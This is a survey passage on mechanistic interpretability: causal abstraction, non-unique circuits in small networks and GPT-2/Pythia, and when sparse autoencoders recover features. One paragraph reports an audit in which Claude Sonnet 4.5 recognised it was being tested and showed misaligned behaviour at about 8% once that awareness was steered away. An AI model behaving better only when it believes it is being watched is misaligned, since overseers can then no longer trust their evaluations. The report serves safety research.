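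Researchers have, however, used linear maps to locate variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that is stored non-linearly. But most searches could only have found linearly stored variables, which weakens this as evidence for linear storage. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, uses orthogonal maps to study how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the close match between linear IIA and Pythia's accuracy favours linear storage, but say they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may learn part of the task.

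### Generalisation as the test

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. They compare the theorem to an older dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational states, then claims of implementation are trivial. David Chalmers and others replied that the mapping must also respect causal structure. The new theorem strengthens Putnam and Searle's argument because its maps do respect causal structure, at least for interchange interventions.

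Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a network can implement an algorithm without the algorithm being a good explanation of it. A map that passes every swap gives real control over the network, but a good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs and after further training. For example, if a child compares two pairs of pictures by judging each pair "same" or "different", we expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle unusual versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

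This does restore a falsifiable claim, that a map fitted to some inputs will also work on others. Sutter and colleagues tested this by using different names for training and testing. On the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model, even complex maps now failed, so the earlier perfect score on that model had evidently depended on names seen in training. On the trained model, RevNets still reached 100% and linear maps did reasonably well.

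Testing on new inputs catches a map that has memorised its examples, but it can miss one that has learned the task. In the equality task, the vectors consist of random real numbers, so practically every test vector was new, and RevNets still scored above 80% on random networks. They also fitted the wrong algorithm to networks whose algorithm was known. A RevNet can learn to compare vectors by itself, and what it learns also works on new vectors. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the required maps as strikingly hard to learn, but this is true mainly of the copying algorithm.

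A finite set of tests also cannot guarantee success on the next input. A comment on the LessWrong post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives the example of a model that an algorithm abstracts correctly on inputs 1 to $n$. Changing only the model's output on input $n+1$ makes the abstraction wrong, although every earlier test still succeeds. Generalisation therefore requires an assumption about the network, such as that it processes new inputs much as it processed the old ones.

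### Limits on the map

In the proof, the swapped activations can lie far from anything the network normally computes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that ordinary patching has this problem too. If natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, then combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at distance $r\sqrt2$ from the origin. Such divergence can be harmless, but it can also activate pathways that the network does not normally use. They trained linear maps with a penalty that keeps swapped activations closer to natural ones, which reduced the divergence in a 7-billion-parameter model without reducing accuracy.

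Requiring the map to use only activations close to natural ones would not by itself block the theorem. If some ordinary input already gives the required output, then by continuity so do activations extremely close to that input's activation, and the map can use one of those. The map must then assign very different coordinates to nearly identical activations, which a limit on how much it may stretch distances would rule out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) has such a limit in its definition of a representation, which uses linear maps in both directions and requires that neither lengthens any vector. This makes the claim non-trivial, but only by assuming linearity again. Non-linear maps with limited stretching in both directions are a possible compromise, although someone would still have to choose the limit.

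*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three safeguards against contrived maps: giving each high-level variable a separate group of low-level variables, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. It acknowledges that these reduce the problem without eliminating it. The theorem supports that caution, since its maps already give each variable a separate coordinate and pass tests that swap several variables. Separate groups help only if there are limits on how the researcher can first re-express the activations.

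In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris propose allowing only subspaces that are consistent with linguistic rules, along with a measure of how localised a representation is. A network can fail the test if researchers fix such a restriction before examining it. The strength of the evidence from a success then depends on how many maps the linguistic theory excludes. The approach also requires a task for which such a theory exists.

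One could also penalise complex maps, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy. Their Pythia results suggest avoiding this trade-off by choosing the kind of map in advance and applying it to both the trained network and a randomly initialised copy. The eight-layer RevNet scores nearly 100% on both, so its success gives no evidence about what the model learned. A linear map that succeeds only after training does give such evidence, though a different algorithm might pass the same comparison.

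## How many explanations fit one small network

The theorem about alignment maps relies on re-expressing activations in complicated ways. Méloux, Portet and colleagues found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that conflicting explanations also arise when researchers leave the neurons as they are. They trained networks small enough for a computer to list candidate explanations and test each one by the field's criteria. They count two explanations of the same behaviour as conflicting if the explanations propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

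### Two search orders

A mechanistic explanation consists of an algorithm and its location in the network, and researchers can look for either one first.

Researchers who start with the location, as in the IOI study, look for a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour. The test is circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's. They then interpret the circuit's parts. Méloux and colleagues test this interpretation for consistency, which is the abstraction condition applied to ordinary runs, without interventions.

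Some researchers start with the algorithm, as in distributed alignment search, and look for neurons that could hold its variables. They accept a match only if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

### Counting explanations for XOR

The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, trained to compute XOR. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and 85 circuits made no errors. They then listed, layer by layer, the logic gates that each neuron in these circuits could stand for. The average circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

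It is easy to see how one neuron can stand for two gates. Suppose that $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$, that $h_2$ is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and that $h_3$ is 1 only if both are 0. The output

$$\frac{1 + h_1 - 3h_2 - h_3}{2}$$

is then exactly the XOR. The activation $h_1$ can be 0, 1 or 2. If we count values above 0.5 as "true", $h_1$ is an OR gate, and if we count only values above 1.5, it is an AND gate. Either way, the three gates together determine the right output, so both interpretations are consistent.

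For the other search order, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, although a network of this depth could in principle implement 56 different formulas for XOR. They found 159 ways to assign the algorithms' variables to neurons with an IIA of 100%, not counting assignments that a broader one already covers. Each algorithm had at least one such assignment, so a perfect score did not determine the algorithm or its location.

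The totals depend on what counts as a circuit or an interpretation. A circuit can have zero error without being small, so some of the 85 circuits may be a smaller circuit plus connections that make no difference. But the interpretation search leaves out gates spread over several neurons, so that count is too low.

### Wider networks, more tasks and real data

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other logic gates and with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they looked for circuits first, and from 8 to 3,700 when they chose the algorithm first. These medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect assignment. In the circuits-first search, they tested only circuits that omit more than 30% of the components,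 so the true numbers are higher.

Training one network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, and changed little after that. A network that computes more gates with the same neurons presumably has less spare capacity for alternative circuits. Language models learn many tasks, but they also have far more neurons, so we can't tell from the toy experiments which effect would dominate.

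The last test used images of handwritten zeros and ones from the MNIST dataset. The network narrowed to three neurons per layer near its end, and these final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The full network must have at least as many, because each one still works when combined with all the earlier layers. The problem therefore also occurs with real data, but the part of the network that Méloux and colleagues searched was as small as the XOR network.

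### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Nobody can list all the circuits of a language model, but researchers can search for counterexamples to the claim that a circuit is unique. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used gradient descent to choose which connections between GPT-2's components to keep, and set the others to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

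On the IOI task, this gave two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both scored the right name higher every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Over twenty runs, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy but had only 11 connections in common. Leaving out the penalty and relying on random starting points raised this number only to 20.

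Chen and colleagues also looked for a core set of connections that the model cannot do without. A chain of just three connections, from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, reached 86.7% accuracy on its own. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, so none is individually necessary, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, worse than guessing between the two names. Searches that had to avoid all three connections also failed on the task as a whole (52.3% accuracy), but succeeded when the order of the names was fixed.

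They prove that circuits with little overlap should be expected. The argument assumes that each connection contributes roughly its own vector to the output. There are so many possible sets of connections that some very different sets must have nearly the same sum. If the right answer leads by a large enough margin, these sets also give the same answers.

Selecting about 1,000 connections out of more than 32,000 by gradient descent is a kind of training, so the search might assemble a circuit that solves the task differently from the full model. Some of their other results suggest this is part of the explanation. When a similar method had to match the model's whole output distribution rather than just the right name, the lowest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6% to 34%.

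How much the circuits overlap also depends on what the removed connections carry. ACDC goes through a network's connections one at a time and removes those with little effect on the output. Chen and colleagues varied the order in which it visited the attention heads. When removed connections carried activations from another prompt, the resulting circuits all shared 174 of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one of them. When removed connections carried zeros, the circuits all shared 302 of 6,951.

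### One computation or several

Circuits that differ in structure may still do the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt ended with five words that had appeared earlier in it, and the model had to repeat the word that had followed them. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on prompts grouped into bands by how common their words were, and obtained 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and two from different bands by 36.6%.

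The circuits nevertheless behaved much alike:

- A circuit did as well on a fresh set of prompts from its own frequency band as the circuit extracted from those prompts.
- Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits raised accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
- In the four larger models, connections found under at least three of the five prompt conditions were enough for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.
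- In the same four models, swapping activations between bands had the predicted effect at least 94% of the time.

Circuits transferred less well from common words to rarer ones (71.7% in the largest model) than from rarer words to common ones (92.1%). Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also used small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In these models, the circuits differed in function as well as structure. They conclude that circuit discovery draws samples from an equivalence class of interchangeable circuits.

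This was visible only because they kept exactly the connections ACDC had selected. Many studies instead keep all outgoing connections of every selected component. Doing so raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, which makes an incomplete circuit look faithful.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes the conclusion that the circuits are interchangeable. Mahale examines whether circuits could serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Mahale ran circuit discovery on the IOI task in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit, and used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about which layers are mainly responsible and how widely the computation is spread.

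Pairs of analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement named the early layers, and the next most common named the late layers. Using the same evaluation metric, the most influential setting, reduced disagreement only to 59.4%. Circuit size mattered more than the metric. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, disagreement fell to 27.1%, versus 38.2% for random circuits.

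The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. Mahale also computed Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more often two circuits succeed on the same examples than their accuracies would produce by chance. Kappa was 0.015, close to zero, and Mahale infers that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

However, the two studies included very different circuits. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size. Circuits that perform at chance have little basis for agreement. Among more accurate circuits, agreement reached 92%, similar to the 78% to 93% that Makou and colleagues report. Kappa stayed low because the few errors fell on different sentences. Mahale's results are good evidence that defensible settings can lead to contradictory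 reports, but weaker evidence that accurate circuits compute the answer in different ways.

### Changing the prompt or the estimate

Changing the form of the prompt, which Makou and colleagues kept fixed, seems to matter more. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 small had to make a verb agree with its subject. The circuits formed two groups according to sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task was faithful to another variant in fewer than half of the 136 pairs tested. For some pairs of IOI variants, neither circuit worked on the other variant.

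These results are consistent with a single mechanism per template. They suggest that what researchers call one task can involve several behaviours, each with its own explanation. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that their three connections were avoidable once the order of the names was fixed. In the XOR case, by contrast, the competing explanations all describe a single fixed behaviour.

Some of the variation is estimation error. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard point out that a circuit depends on the sampled prompts and the selection procedure as well as on the model. A common way to score a connection is to multiply the total change in its activation $a$ between two inputs by the average slope of the output metric $M$. Wu and colleagues instead move from one input to the other in small steps $x^0, x^1, \dots, x^K$ and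 multiply each slope by the change in that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big).$$

If the output is a sum of separate branches, this score approaches each branch's actual effect as the steps get smaller, and it provably ranks the branches correctly, whereas the older score can rank them wrongly. Circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much with the new score as with the older one, and often more, but the differences between templates remained.

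### Neuron groups with substitutes

A circuit's stability also depends on the size of its parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components are consistent across examples of a task, but are largely made up of the same MLP blocks regardless of the task. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

For a small enough group of neurons, one can test every subset. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three language models (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons per question and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate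 answer. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4, 8 or 7 neurons, depending on the model. Among the cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were more common when the model had only slightly preferred the right answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for this comparison after seeing some of the data. Finding several subsets that can change an answer does not show that each is a separate mechanism for producing the right one.

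Another experiment shows why random neurons are an insufficient control. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero in a smaller model reduced its preference for the correct capital city by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The neurons affected the answer, but there was no evidence that they carried information about the particular city.

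### Testing whether two interpretations are equivalent

If many circuits can implement one algorithm, comparing single circuits is the wrong test of whether two models work alike. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva propose comparing sets: two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test, Congruity, does not require anyone to state the algorithm. It makes variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then checks how often a variant's activations are closer to those of its own parent than to those of the other model. If $p$ is that fraction, averaged over both models, the score is

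$$1 - |2p - 1|.$$

The score is 1 if the variants are equally likely to be closer to either model, and 0 if they are always closer to their own.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on six known algorithms that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, with 100 networks for each. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm. They averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the IOI task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

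They also prove bounds in both directions. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the interpretations, the upper bound has the form

$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \text{error terms},$$

where $d_{\text{interp}}$ is the distance between the two sets of implementations, $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the models' activations after the best linear fit, and $\kappa_i$ is the largest distance between two implementations of $A_i$. Similar activations are therefore strong evidence of equivalence only if each algorithm's implementations resemble one another. In practice, the test also needs a circuit to begin with, since someone has to decide which components are safe to alter. For the IOI task, Sun and Toneva took the circuits from published studies, so an error there would carry over.

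### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation need not be unique. On a pragmatic view, it is good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind have moved in this direction. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how the team stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely, in favour of work it can test on current models. In the accompanying essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues recommend judging research by proxy tasks, which are measurable and chosen because success on them would indicate progress towards a real safety goal.

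Nanda and colleagues' main example is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, but it was also good at recognising that it was being tested. Researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, which did not require a complete circuit, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues also say that they learned more about sparse autoencoders from practical tasks than from months of improving reconstruction scores. One commenter objected that demanding that research have a path to impact discourages the curiosity-driven work behind major scientific discoveries.

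Joshi and colleagues reply that the pragmatic criterion assumes some identifiability. Success on a proxy task supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. They give examples of methods that worked locally and then failed, such as edits to a model's knowledge that did not hold when someone rephrased the question. The Sonnet audit depends on a similar assumption, that the steering vector reduced the model's awareness of the tests without causing misbehaviour in some other way. If that assumption is false, the 8% figure does not measure misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

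This argument requires only that all the remaining explanations agree about the case that matters, so the circuit need only be unique up to a suitable equivalence class. The copying circuits in Pythia come close to this for the prompts that Makou and colleagues tested. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. For networks, however, nobody has a general proof that two explanations will agree on untested inputs. The studies of templates show that explanations that are equivalent on one set of prompts may disagree on another.

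Those who want a single explanation can tighten the criteria. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough. Sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they consider a difference of one neuron a poor reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states, with a causal justification for anything left out, or to pass several independent kinds of test. Chen and colleagues' results give some support to stricter criteria, since circuits that had to match the full output distribution overlapped much more. But even then, the least similar pair on the IOI task shared only about a third of their connections.

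## When sparse autoencoders recover a model's features

Circuits consist of neurons, heads and connections that already exist in the network, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn new candidate parts, which are directions in activation space. Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 address whether these are the directions the network uses.

### Superposition

Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe as representing more features than there are dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being written in French. The standard model is the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis with more feature directions ($n$) than dimensions ($d$),

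$$h = Wx = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i \ge 0$ is how strongly it is present. At most $d$ directions can be mutually orthogonal, so some must overlap.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with colours. Let red, green and blue be three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so a dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) have the same activation. If at most two of the three colours can be present at once, only one combination of amounts can produce each activation.

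Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, says how many dimensions this takes. If at most $k$ of $n$ features are active, stable recovery needs a dimension of at least order

$$k \ln(n/k),$$

and for random directions this order is also enough. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, it comes to $10 \ln 1000 \approx 69$, before a constant factor. A layer with a few hundred dimensions could thus carry 10,000 features, as long as only ten are active at a time.

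This figure applies to a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of an activation. Shi and colleagues note that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in $k$. The choice of decoder matters even when two features share one dimension, as in $h = x_1 - x_2$. If the two are rarely active together, the positive part of $h$ almost always gives $x_1$ and the negative part gives $x_2$, but no linear function of $h$ explains more than half the variance of either feature.

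### What an SAE optimises and what recovery would mean

An SAE encodes an activation as a longer vector $z$, the code, and then reconstructs the activation from it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary of learned directions, usually of length 1. In the original version, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and training minimises reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

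$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The newer TopK version drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of the code.

Reconstruction error alone is not enough to identify a model's features. Suppose a network has four features, pointing up, down, left and right in a plane. An SAE whose four directions are rotated by 45 degrees from these still reconstructs every activation perfectly, but it needs two directions to represent each feature. For a feature of strength 1, the SAE's coefficients sum to 1.41, compared with 1 for the true directions, so a penalty on this sum favours the true directions.

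A sparse autoencoder recovers the true features if each one has its own direction in the dictionary and its own entry in the code, up to permutation and scale.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers cannot directly check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has recovered them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a weaker, testable criterion: two SAEs trained independently on the same kind of data should end up with nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. SAEs that disagree can't both have recovered the true features. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both could be wrong in the same way.

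### A good code can exist without the SAE finding it

Compressed sensing assumes known directions $W$ and allows a slow search for the sparsest code, whereas an SAE has to learn the directions and computes the code in a single step.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study only the single step. They give the encoder the true directions, let each feature be either 0 or 1, and ask when $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$ is nonzero for exactly the active features. In one example, 50 directions in 25 dimensions have pairwise inner products of $+1/7$ or $-1/7$. If three features are active, the inner product of $h$ with an inactive feature's direction is at most $3/7$, and with an active feature's direction it is at least $1 - 2/7 = 5/7$, so a threshold separates them. If four are active, both bounds are $4/7$, and a threshold is no longer guaranteed to separate them. In the paper's illustration, the encoder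 still identifies six active features correctly because the overlaps partly cancel.

In general, the single step works for every set of active features up to a size of order $\sqrt d$, and for most random sets up to order $d/\log n$. These guarantees are weak at realistic sizes. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 directions and 40 active features on 768-dimensional activations. Compressed sensing requires about 185 dimensions for this, ignoring constants, so a good code could well exist. But even if the directions were spread as evenly as possible, the worst-case guarantee would cover only 15 active features. The guarantee for random sets, with its constants included, covers about 3 at 99% probability, and it covers more than the worst-case guarantee only once layers are roughly ten times as wide.

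Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, show that an SAE can learn every feature's direction correctly and still get the features' strengths wrong. They consider SAEs without biases whose encoder is the transpose of the decoder. In one example, three features have strengths (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), and the last two point in opposite directions. The SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0), so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first. The reconstruction is perfect even though two of the three strengths are off by 0.8. No decoder could have done better, because both sets of strengths produce the same activation.

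The second example uses the three directions from the colour illustration, with strengths (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). A better answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0), which gives exactly the same activation with two features, but the single-step encoder doesn't find it. This failure is therefore partly due to the SAE, whereas the first example shows a limit of superposition itself.

In their positive theorem, Cui and colleagues state that recovery becomes complete as the features become so sparse that almost every activation contains at most one. The theorem assumes that no two feature directions form an acute angle. At most $2d$ directions can satisfy this in $d$ dimensions, so a 768-dimensional layer could have no more than 1,536 features, far fewer than researchers usually look for. They also state that the solution is unique when the SAE has exactly as many directions as there are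 features. But their loss has no sparsity penalty, and the SAE rotated by 45 degrees is a counterexample because it meets the stated conditions and has zero error. Uniqueness therefore needs a further sparsity requirement.

One remedy is to give less weight to reconstruction error on dimensions where many features overlap. The true overlap is unknown, so the method uses the variance of each dimension as a stand-in. In simulations with 200 features in 20 dimensions, this brought the recovered feature strengths closer to their true values when the features were not very sparse. On Pythia-160M, it raised the average automatic interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points, although a high score is weak evidence that the autoencoder has recovered the model's features.

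### Whether the network stores its features linearly

All these results assume that activations are linear in the features. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when training produces a network with this property. In their model, hidden variables $z$ generate the input through an unknown invertible function and determine the label through $p(y \mid z) = \mathrm{softmax}(W^* z)$. The rank $n'$ of $W^*$ is the number of independent combinations of the variables that affect the label. The network has $m$ neurons before a final linear layer, and they assume that training finds the global optimum.

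If $m \ge n'$, the part of the activations that affects the prediction is a linear function of $z$. If $m < n'$, the best network is generally nonlinear, and the variables cannot be recovered even up to a linear transformation. It is unclear which case applies to language models, since they predict tens of thousands of tokens from far fewer dimensions.

In the linear regime, $z$ can be recovered even when it has more entries than there are neurons, provided that at most $k$ variables are active and no nonzero combination of up to $2k$ variables cancels out in the activations. Two different codes with at most $k$ active variables then can't give the same activation, because their difference would be a combination of up to $2k$ variables that cancels out. The true code is therefore the sparsest one that gives the observed activation.

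Recovering the variables without labels is harder. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, a supervised sparse decoder recovered them almost perfectly at every sparsity level tested. Unsupervised dictionary learning reached a correlation of about 0.86 when one variable was active at a time, and did notably worse when more were active. Zhou and Klindt consider the largest gap in their theory to be the assumption that real data come from a true sparse process.

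### When two SAEs must agree

Nelson and colleagues first prove that two SAEs can have identical dictionaries and equal reconstruction error but activate different features on the same input. This can happen when the dictionary contains four directions in one plane, because any vector in that plane is a combination of the first two and also of the last two.

To exclude this, they require the dictionary $D$ to roughly preserve lengths,

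$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2,$$

for every code $z$ that uses only features active on one or the other of two inputs. This means that features which occur in the data must be close to orthogonal to each other. The classical version of the condition covers every possible combination of features, which is infeasible to check, whereas this one can be estimated from samples. The theorem has three further assumptions:

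- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every activation with an error of at most $\epsilon$.
- The sets of active features are varied enough that no two features always occur together.
- Within each set, the strengths vary freely instead of moving in lockstep.

The two dictionaries and the two sets of codes then agree up to order and sign, with a discrepancy that goes to zero as $\epsilon$ does. While formalising the proof in Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, Nelson and colleagues found their original version of the last assumption too weak and strengthened it. The Lean proof covers non-probabilistic equivalents of the theorems.

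They then changed the standard TopK SAE step by step to bring it closer to the theory. The table shows how much the sets of active features overlapped when two SAEs trained with different random seeds encoded the same input. The synthetic data came from 4,096 random directions.

| SAE | Overlap, synthetic data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 11% | 40% | 0.166 |
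| Also allows negative coefficients | 49% | 63% | 0.177 |
| Also penalises violations of the length condition | 49% | 53% | 0.179 |
| Also computes the code in five steps | 99.7% | 38% | 0.148 |

The last version is almost perfectly stable on synthetic data, but on Pythia it is the least stable of the four, despite having the lowest error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training settles on different solutions. The theorem's guarantee is also weak at this level of error, because it becomes tight only as the error approaches zero. The activations have length 1, so an error of 0.148 leaves about 15% of their squared length unexplained.

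### What paired texts add

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, avoid part of the problem by changing the data. They train on the difference between the activations of two texts. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in judgement, colour and texture but not in shape or object. If activations are linear in the concepts, everything the two texts share cancels:

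$$\tilde h - h = W(\tilde x - x) = W_V(\tilde x - x)_V,$$

where $V$ is the set of concepts that ever change within a pair. The model may have many more concepts than dimensions, but the autoencoder only has to separate those in $V$. Nobody needs to label which concepts changed in a given pair.

First, if the directions in $W_V$ are linearly independent and the changes are varied enough, perfect reconstruction determines the concept changes up to an invertible linear mixing. Second, the autoencoder must use no more nonzero entries on average than the true number of changed concepts, which rules out any mixing other than permutation and rescaling. This second step requires that, for each concept, every other concept changes in at least one of the pairs where that concept stays fixed. It also requires the sizes of the changes to vary continuously.

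Linear independence means that $V$ can't contain more concepts than the layer has dimensions, so the method recovers features only where there is no superposition among the ones that vary. The method also can't isolate concepts that always change together across the pairs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues give sentiment and topic as an example. In practice, a penalty that is easier to optimize replaces the count of nonzero entries, and the true number of varying concepts is unknown. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues report that recovery remains reasonable when the autoencoder has more entries than needed.

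### Features that change with the random seed

Measurements show that ordinary SAEs are far from recovering a unique set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Two with about 33,000 features, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Even among nine such Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

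The overlap also fell as the dictionary grew, so a larger SAE doesn't simply add features to a fixed list. Longer training increased the overlap. Some unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only about 0.1.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed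 to compensate for their lower frequency.

Stability partly depends on the type of SAE. With the original sparsity penalty, under 1% of features were unstable, but the SAEs explained only 83% to 86% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main TopK version. Gerasimov and colleagues largely avoided this trade-off by pooling features from many runs, initializing a new SAE with the most reproducible ones, and training it briefly.

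### High scores on random networks

Many studies judge SAE features by automatic interpretability scores. One language model describes what the texts that activate a feature have in common, and another uses the description to predict whether new texts will activate the feature. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with randomised parameters. In many settings, the interpretability and reconstruction scores were similar to those for trained models. A likely reason is that even a random network gives different words different activations, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to a particular word and is easy to describe. Such a feature reflects the text more than it reflects anything the network has learned.

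*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), as Shi and colleagues describe it, reports that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

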